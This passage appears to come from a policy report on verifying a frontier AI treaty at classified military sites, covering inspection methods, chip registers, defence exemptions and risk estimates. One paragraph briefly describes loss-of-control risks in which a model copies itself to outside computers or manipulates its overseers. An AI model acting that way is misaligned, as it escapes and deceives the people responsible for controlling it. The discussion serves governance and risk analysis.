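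Drafters of an AI treaty could copy most of these steps, but not the list of things a state may shield. A state can cover the computers in a chemical plant and log them off because they are usually incidental, but in a data centre the computers are what inspectors have come to check. The timetable is also too slow, because chemicals may leave traces in walls and soil for months, while a finished computation leaves only records. An AI treaty would therefore have to require sites to keep those records continuously, even when nobody has requested an inspection.

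Nobody knows how well managed access works when one government really suspects another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections, and its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no party has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW regularly trains for one, but in May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not yet designated the points where inspectors may enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the team could use. In the United States, the President also has statutory power to refuse inspectors.

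### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

The 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme showed that inspectors who checked only declared material could miss a great deal. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. By the end of 2018, 133 countries had an additional protocol in force, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

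The IAEA (2026) model text, drawn up for all countries with safeguards agreements, requires a state to describe every building on a nuclear site, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where this involves no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or to stop knowledge useful for weapons from spreading, but inspectors must still be able to establish that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state that cannot admit inspectors to certain locations must try to satisfy them by other means.

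The United States adopted the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol almost unchanged but added a national security exclusion. It does not have to apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places or information associated with them. It may also use managed access at such places, so it can choose between concealing part of a site and excluding the whole site, without the IAEA having a say.

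Congress then made part of that choice in advance. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* forbids anyone to declare to the IAEA, or open to inspection under the protocol, any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Officials have more discretion over private contractors' sites. The Pentagon's procurement rules, known as DFARS, require a programme's manager either to assess how inspectors could safely be let in or to justify the exclusion in writing. Requiring written reasons is a useful discipline, but the reasons go to an American office and not to the IAEA.

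The exclusion does little harm to other countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so an inspector at an American warhead plant would not have found a violation. In *22 USC 8101*, Congress describes US participation in the protocol as completely voluntary and says it may encourage other countries to accept inspections. Under the AI reporting rule, by contrast, no party has a right to carry out unreported runs. The same exclusion would exempt the sites that other parties most need to check, and because the government would not declare those sites, the other parties would not learn how many there were.

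### A box with two lights

Managed access works well when the secret is next to the thing inspectors need to see, but not when that thing is itself secret, because covering it hides the evidence. The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, but some of it was still in the form of weapon parts whose shape and composition were classified. The two governments were not free to show these parts to international inspectors, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries make nuclear weapons.

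Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes the solution in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The experts first looked for an instrument that could confirm the plutonium without being able to record anything classified, but found none. They then turned to an **information barrier**, a sealed system that makes a secret measurement, compares it with an unclassified limit and displays only whether the object passes.

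As Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, recounts, the system answered three questions about a closed container:

- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
- Is there more of it than an agreed minimum?

One detector measured gamma rays, which identify plutonium and show its mix of isotopes. The plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. Another detector counted neutrons to help work out the plutonium's mass. Inspectors saw a green light for yes or a red light for no, and the system shut down if anyone opened it.

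The experts also limited their goal to proving that an object contained a militarily significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium. They considered confirming that it was a warhead, or even a particular model of warhead, but decided that this would create far greater security problems.

The hardest technical problem was trust in the box. If the IAEA supplied it, American or Russian officials would examine it by secret methods, and the IAEA could not be sure they had left it unchanged. If the host country supplied it, the inspectors would have little reason to believe its green light. The three sides agreed that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together.

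By November 2001 the two countries had almost agreed on a model legal text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations had little interest in it and the project ended the following year. American and Russian laboratories continued without the IAEA, demonstrating a working prototype in 2009 and testing it until 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. No government adopted the system for real inspections. The IAEA never authenticated the prototype, and the experts never developed the method for uranium.

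Research on verifying warheads has continued since then. Nicholas (2023), in a retrospective from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists several American programmes to develop verification tools and train experts, and cites the US government's view in 2022 that future treaties will need new technical capabilities. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports on a workshop exercise about verifying warheads. The participants were still working out how much intrusion a negotiator should accept in return for confidence.

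An information barrier is an attractive model for an AI treaty because the treaty's question could also have a yes-or-no answer. Inspectors can measure plutonium's radiation without the owner's help, and no government can alter that radiation. A past training run gives off no such signal, so the machine behind the barrier would have to work from records that the inspected state had made, and the treaty would also need a way to check them.

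### Six ways to check an AI site

| Method | What it would show | What it would reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | The most computation that a state's declared chips could perform | The number of chips and where they are | A register is possible soon; secure remote location checks need more work |
| Data centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | The site's location, layout and equipment | Ready now |
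| Checks built into hardware | What the chips computed, perhaps as a yes or no | Very little if the device is sound, and possibly a great deal if it is not | Years away for use between rivals |
| Re-running samples | Whether a reported run took place as recorded | Code, data and model, but only inside the sealed facility | Needs research and a facility that both sides trust |
| Cleared personnel | Violations that staff know about or cleared inspectors notice | Potentially anything that those people see | Ready now, with uncertain results |
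| Intelligence gathering | Large undeclared sites, and sometimes what happens inside | Whatever the agency can find, without the state's consent | In use now, but weak on small sites |

Chip declarations set a ceiling on what a state can train. An Nvidia H100 AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 of these chips need about 145 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state that truly has only 1,000 would need four years. A network of servers could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message, since no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million over several years, but it would work only if the chip's owner could not extract its cryptographic key.

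Inspectors can count chips and install cameras today. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This is encouraging for commercial sites, but defence ministries are very reluctant to grant access. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or running one.

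Checks built into hardware come closest to an information barrier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sealing a small "guarantee processor" in with each AI chip to record what the chip does. It suggests that a military data centre could have no connection to outside networks and release only minimal statements of compliance.

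Aarne and Petrie's proposal runs into the same problem of trust as the plutonium detector. They suggest that rival countries could design the processor together, or that each bloc could supply its own and the device would lock if the processors' results differed. Experts would also test a random sample of devices. If 1,000 devices had been altered, testing one in every thousand finished devices would give the experts a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

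Estimates of when such hardware could be ready differ. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 18 months to four years of development, followed by another four years before enough chips have it. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for testing and use in less than two years, because engineers could add it to existing chips. Both estimates assume a serious effort. Another design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would monitor a whole cluster's connection to the outside world instead of individual chips. It might suit a commercial site better than an isolated military one, which sends little to the outside.

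**Re-running samples** tests the state's training records directly. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used next. Later, a separate computer starts from one saved copy, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether it arrives at the next copy. If it does, that part of the record is probably true. The computer needs the real code and data, so it must be in a sealed facility. The inspected state has to trust that nothing will leak from the facility, and the inspectors have to trust the results it reports.

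*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes this method's guarantees as statistical, so the method gives strong evidence but not proof. In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it, but generating such a proof still takes far too much computation for a frontier training run.

Staff may know about violations that no instrument records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, because the result depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. These methods are less certain to work for classified programmes, where governments select staff for loyalty and prosecute those who disclose secrets. A treaty would have to require each party to make it legal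 for staff to report an unrecorded run to a cleared inspector.

Intelligence agencies will watch their rivals' data centres whatever the treaty provides. Their findings can help inspectors, as they did when the IAEA sought access to North Korea's undeclared plutonium. But an agency may not want to reveal how it knows something, and a third country cannot easily judge its claims.

Baker and colleagues conclude that these approaches could reinforce one another, since each could separately provide evidence of compliance. They expect that states could still circumvent the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. A treaty signed in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on declarations, inspectors, staff and spies.

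### A legal package for classified sites

The technology would be of little use if a ministry could lawfully keep everyone out, or if inspectors could ask for anything they liked. The following clauses would add the missing rules to the reporting treaty:

1. **Coverage:** *The duty to report applies to every site, classified or not. Each party shall declare all its AI chips to the technical body. Any site with more than 1,000 of them shall keep sealed records of its computations for two years.*
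2. **Confidential annex:** *For a run at a classified site, the other parties shall learn only its approximate size and the quarter in which it begins. A confidential annex to the report shall give the location, the number of chips and the exact size. The technical body shall not pass the annex to any government. Code and data shall stay at the site.*
3. **Inspectors:** *Inspectors shall hold a security clearance, and none may be a national of the inspected party or of a party that requested the inspection. A party may escort inspectors and reject individuals in advance, but must always accept at least thirty. Each party shall make it a crime for an inspector to disclose secrets.*
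4. **Permitted questions:** *Inspectors may ask whether the chips match the declaration, whether the site has carried out an unreported run above the threshold, and whether each reported run was within 10 per cent of its stated size. They shall answer each question "yes", "no" or "unresolved". They may not ask about a model's purpose, data or abilities, or take copies away.*
5. **Refusal:** *A party may refuse a particular inspection measure if it gives security reasons in writing, but it may not refuse all access to a site. Within 72 hours it shall offer another way to answer the same question. If the technical body finds this inadequate, it shall tell all parties that the question is unresolved. The party shall then receive no reports from others until it resolves the question.*

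The second clause departs from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Their technical body would give the United States and China all the information it received or generated, including declarations and inspection results, to support each country's own intelligence work. Its staff would face criminal penalties for leaks, but anything the American defence ministry told the body would still reach Beijing. The advantage is that neither government would have to trust the body's conclusions. A compromise would be to give both governments the answers to the permitted questions while the body keeps the evidence.

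An AI treaty's secrecy rules should be as binding as the rest of the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that it binds the parties as the articles do. A ministry would then have a legal claim if the technical body mishandled its information, although the claim could not undo a leak.

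The third clause borrows from nuclear safeguards, where a state has three months to reject an inspector. The minimum of thirty stops a government from rejecting everybody. Inspectors can answer "unresolved" because, if limited to yes or no, they would sometimes have to accuse or clear a government on poor evidence.

### The package at one data centre

A defence ministry has 12,000 H100-equivalent chips at a classified site and wants to train a codebreaking model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run will take about four months. Before it starts, the other treaty parties learn that the country will carry out a military training run of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP that quarter. Only the technical body receives the location and the exact figures.

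When inspectors arrive, the ministry covers its network equipment and removes papers. The inspectors choose racks at random and count the chips in them. They also read the electricity meter, since 12,000 of these chips should draw about 12 megawatts.

To check the reported run, the inspectors use 1,000 chips that both sides have examined, kept in a sealed room at the site. The ministry has saved a copy of the model roughly every 17 minutes, which divides the run into 10,000 segments. The inspectors pick 60 segments at random, and the chips take about nine days to repeat them. The inspectors see the 60 results but not the model. If one segment in twenty were false, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment.

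The ministry might refuse to let the sealed computer process some segments because they contain intercepted messages. It would have to give that reason in writing and offer an alternative, such as letting a few cleared inspectors watch its own staff repeat those segments. The technical body might find this too weak and record the size of the run as unresolved, so the other parties would know that the answer was incomplete.

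Showing that the site did nothing else is much harder. Its chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the reported run accounts for only a third of their capacity. The ministry will say that analysts used the rest to run finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions software that recognised training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise training.

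How much inspectors can verify therefore depends on the threshold. The whole site would need 24 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors might well notice a gap of that length in the records. It would need only 35 minutes for a run of 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold drafters have proposed, and no inspection could account for a year of classified work to within 35 minutes. A treaty could still require governments to report such small runs, but its drafters should admit that they are trusting governments to do so honestly.

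### What would stay out of sight

All of this applies to sites that the government has declared, and the largest gap is in finding undeclared ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, mainly from their large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

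Those estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government is trying to, the other parties cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips could complete the codebreaking run in five months. Smaller sites matter more if the threshold is low, since 100 chips could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in three days. They will also matter more as training becomes more efficient and developers get better at training one model across several sites.

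Even at a declared site, inspectors could not establish what the ministry intends to do with its model or whether it has sent a copy elsewhere. They could test the model's abilities only if the treaty allowed it, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still young.

Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need, so the parties could register each new chip at the factory and track it to its data centre. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Researchers at Epoch AI have linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. The register would also have to include every chip that a defence ministry buys, because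 an exemption for military purchases would let a government lawfully supply secret sites with chips.

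## Can a frontier AI treaty exclude defence and still work?

If a treaty exempted defence ministries, inspectors could not ask which chips those ministries buy or what they train on them. Critics of such exemptions argue that the rest of the treaty would then be hollow. Their argument has four steps:

1. The gravest hazards of AI come from building and running the most capable models, whoever does it.
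2. A large share of that work already takes place inside state and military projects, or could move there.
3. Nobody checks the exempt work.
4. Governments will not restrain their civilian developers while their rivals' exempt projects race ahead.

The weakest of these claims in late 2026 is that states already do much of the work, but a treaty exemption could help make it true.

### Does it matter who builds the model?

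*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what could go wrong if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The risks it lists, including theft and loss of control, would apply equally to a private company. A model might copy itself to outside computers or manipulate the people overseeing it, possibly before its training was complete.

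A limit on training is also hard to justify if it depends on who is training the model. If runs above a certain size are too dangerous for a company because nobody can reliably control the resulting model, they are too dangerous for an army. The limit is probably too low for companies as well if an army can carry out such runs safely.

Who builds advanced AI matters more for the risk of misuse than for the risk of losing control. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare several futures, including a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in that future, but the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious users as low, because few outsiders would have access to the models. They rate both risks as high if private companies continue under light regulation.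 These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favour an international halt, so they are not neutral, but it is sensible to distinguish the two risks.

Another objection is that the most capable models may not be the main danger. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, worried more about armies repurposing systems designed for civilian tasks, and thought it unclear what military benefit advanced models offered over lesser ones. The Pentagon no longer seems to share that doubt. Vincent reported that Emil Michael wanted several suppliers partly because a single model might fall behind the frontier and leave American forces worse off.

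### Who builds frontier models in late 2026

Private companies build frontier AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Companies also own most of the supercomputers needed for this work. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their share of the total performance of AI supercomputers rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines. However, a government can get access to computers it doesn't own by renting them from a company.

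The US military buys frontier models rather than building them. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the military added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini. But one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents.

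The companies also develop tools specifically for the military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts with the same maximum value as Anthropic's, and all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses such as combat, logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks. In a companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A private company can therefore do defence development.

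Less is publicly known about what China's armed forces build or buy. Scher and colleagues judged in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist anywhere, but warned that this could change as governments recognised what was at stake.

Several proposals would bring frontier development into the state. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of chips. That could in effect stop frontier training anywhere else, although experts dispute whether the Act would work this way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments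 that would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling for public ownership.

None of this has happened, and the ideas have opponents. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, describes the demand for control as following every major technological revolution. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is.

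States do not currently do a large share of frontier training, but it is plausible that they will, and some treaty designers plan for it. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be involved in future major AI projects, and they treat well-resourced governments as the main threat to an agreement.

### What an exempt project would still answer to

Outsiders can learn little about how governments regulate their own military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey. Exemptions for defence recurred across the sample, and the rules that governments apply instead are often unpublished, so researchers cannot tell whether a government has unpublished rules or none at all. Foreign intelligence agencies know more, but they face the same difficulty.

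Still, a project outside the treaty could be subject to strict domestic control. No defence ministry wants to lose control of its own model. For a centralised American project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes fixed risk levels at which work must stop, a protected channel for staff who disagree, and a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse new training runs. A project run this way might well be safer than a lightly regulated company.

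But she is describing safeguards for a project that does not exist, and domestic rules are easy to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Changing a treaty duty takes longer, and the other parties hear about it. Domestic oversight also does little to reassure a rival, because China would have only the US government's word that an American board was working well.

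However, Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes will have bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. A treaty that registered every chip could therefore reveal roughly how large an exempt programme was, even if it placed no limits on what the programme did.

### Would governments restrain companies while armies race?

A frontier AI treaty that excludes defence may fail because leads in AI are short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped frontier AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A government that limited its companies while a rival's military trained AI models freely could therefore lose its lead in months.

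A state that applied the treaty's limits to its companies would also limit its own army, if that army buys commercial models. The obvious remedy would be for the army to train its own models. A strict treaty with a defence exemption could therefore create the state projects that its critics fear.

There is some reason to doubt this pessimism, because states have kept partial treaties while competing in areas the treaties did not cover. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were harder to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted it and went on testing underground for decades. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers each had, then fitted more warheads to their missiles.

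These treaties are weaker precedents than they look, because they restrained armed forces directly. Every weapon test that the 1963 treaty stopped was military. It banned tests based on where they took place, not who conducted them. Its main success was reducing radioactive fallout, which came mostly from the tests it banned. An AI treaty that exempted defence, by contrast, would leave out projects that could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

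The European Union is a closer example. It adopted the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models without waiting for the American or Chinese militaries to accept any obligations. But those duties do not stop a company from training a larger model.

Whether a treaty can exclude defence and still work therefore depends heavily on how much it demands. Governments may well require their companies to test models and report training runs even if rival armies remain exempt, because they give up little by doing so. They are much less likely to ban those companies from training frontier models.

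### Drafts that bind armies too

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no general exemption for defence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft would bind state and military projects as follows:

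- **Training:** Each state promises neither to conduct nor to permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- **Approval:** Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Chinese official would therefore have to approve the Pentagon's runs, and an American official the Chinese army's.
- **Chips:** Every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored facility.
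- **Special permissions:** The technical body may exempt activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The list does not mention defence, but it includes other activities that the body's director deems safe.
- **Sensitive sites:** Inspectors may use different methods according to a site's importance to national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and tighter security rules for those who enter.

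The commentary on the last of these provisions acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored, and that some of these centres have nothing to do with AI. It says that inspectors must still verify that nobody is using them for dangerous AI work. It also admits that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if governments thought them unfair.

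The draft is weak on military sites because the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own bases. Such an inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which would at first consist of those two countries. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue even if an inspection were blocked. An alternative, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would prevent such a block by giving 15 countries seats on the council and letting a majority order an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, which a great power would probably find harder to accept.

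As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would also let parties sabotage or attack facilities developing superintelligence, with no exception for military ones. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Governments that keep defence outside

Most governments that have negotiated AI rules hold that defence can be excluded. As Csernatoni summarises it, the European Union argues that its members have a sovereign right to ensure their own security and to protect advanced defence capabilities. This argument concerns who should have authority over military AI, and it does not show that a military model is safer than a commercial one.

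She thinks the argument is getting weaker, because military AI has effects across borders and EU countries already cooperate closely on defence, for example through the European Defence Fund. But it is much easier to cooperate with allies than to disclose information to a rival. France, for example, can share a research budget with Germany without telling China which AI models it is training.

Governments' better argument for excluding defence is that a treaty covering it might never come into force. A treaty limited to civilian developers could still improve testing and security at the companies that now build nearly all frontier models.

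A use-based carve-out falls between these positions. It would exempt the use of AI in weapons but not large-scale training. The MIRI agreement makes a similar division. It would stop an army from training a frontier model, but it contains no general ban on using existing models in war, and it permits AI designed for particular applications. A government could accept this division without accepting MIRI's very low limit on training.

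### How much would an exemption leave covered?

An exemption can grow if governments relabel civilian work as defence work. Suppose a treaty exempts 10 per cent of the world's frontier computing, and governments relabel a share *r* of the rest. The treaty then covers 0.9 × (1 − *r*) of the total.

| Share of the remaining computing relabelled | Share of all frontier computing still covered |
|---|---|
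| None | 90% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 18% |

The starting figure of 10 per cent is an assumption. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the public share at about 15 per cent, but this includes universities and civilian laboratories, so the military share was presumably smaller.

Governments could relabel more civilian AI projects as defence if the exemption required only a defence purpose than if it required a ministry to own the computers. Developers would also have more reason to seek the defence label under a stricter treaty. Few would reorganise a project to avoid filing a report, but if the treaty banned large training runs, a defence contract could become the only lawful way to build a frontier model.

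The defence label could expose a data centre to attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It remains unclear how this applies to data centres and models that serve both civilians and armies. A company with customers around the world might hesitate to call its largest data centre a defence facility, although the danger may seem remote in peacetime.

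### Why 90 per cent coverage can mislead

A single project needs only a small share of the world's computing power. Suppose the world has 20 million frontier AI chips, each only as fast as an H100. A treaty that covered 99.9 per cent of them would leave out 20,000, which could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks. This is why Scher and colleagues stress the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years from now 20,000 chips could do what would take 180,000 today.

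The effect on risk depends on which projects are exempt. In a second illustration, ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the treaty's safeguards reduce this to 0.1 per cent for each developer they cover. The numbers are invented, and the developers' risks are assumed to be independent.

| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year |
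|---|---|
| No treaty | 9.6% |
| All ten developers covered | 1.0% |
| One exempt, with the usual 1% risk | 1.9% |
| Five exempt, each with the usual 1% risk | 5.4% |
| One exempt, with a 5% risk | 5.9% |

With one ordinary project exempt, the treaty still removes about four fifths of the risk, which counts against calling every such treaty ineffective. But the exempt project accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. If that project is five times as dangerous as the others, exempting it alone is worse than exempting five ordinary ones.

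An exempt project might well be unusually dangerous, because a government would be most tempted to use the exemption for its largest and most secret training run, perhaps under pressure to finish before a rival. If only the world's most advanced project could cause a catastrophe and that project were exempt, the treaty could cover nearly all developers without reducing the risk.

### Three aims that exclusion damages unequally

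**Preventing a catastrophe from one project** is the aim that a defence exemption harms most. The treaty has to cover every project that could cause the catastrophe, and the exemption may leave out the most likely one. The harm is limited while companies build all the leading models, but it would become severe if a government started its own frontier programme or took over a company's. The treaty's text would stay the same, so the parties might not notice how much protection they had lost.

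**Reducing accidents and misuse overall** suffers least from excluding defence. Most people who use frontier models, including soldiers, use commercial ones, so better testing and security at the companies would protect them even if the treaty didn't cover the military. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under a national project. Thieves could still steal a military model, and a ministry that hid an accident would deprive other developers of a warning, but these losses should be roughly proportional to the amount of exempt work.

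A defence exemption can weaken trust even if no exempt project exists. A government cannot easily prove that it has none, and its rivals have reason to assume the worst. Seismometers could detect the larger underground nuclear tests, so each superpower could follow some of the testing that the treaty allowed the other to do. AI training runs produce no comparable signal that other countries could detect from abroad.

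A treaty could reduce this damage by exempting military projects from its limits while still requiring states to report them. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical first step towards their full agreement, in which the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs. They would also exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems, giving each system's purpose, its hardware and the location of the data centres, but not its parameters or algorithms. If these accounts left out the armed forces, they would mostly cover companies that each government already watches closely. Including even a rough figure for military AI training would give the other side information that is not public.
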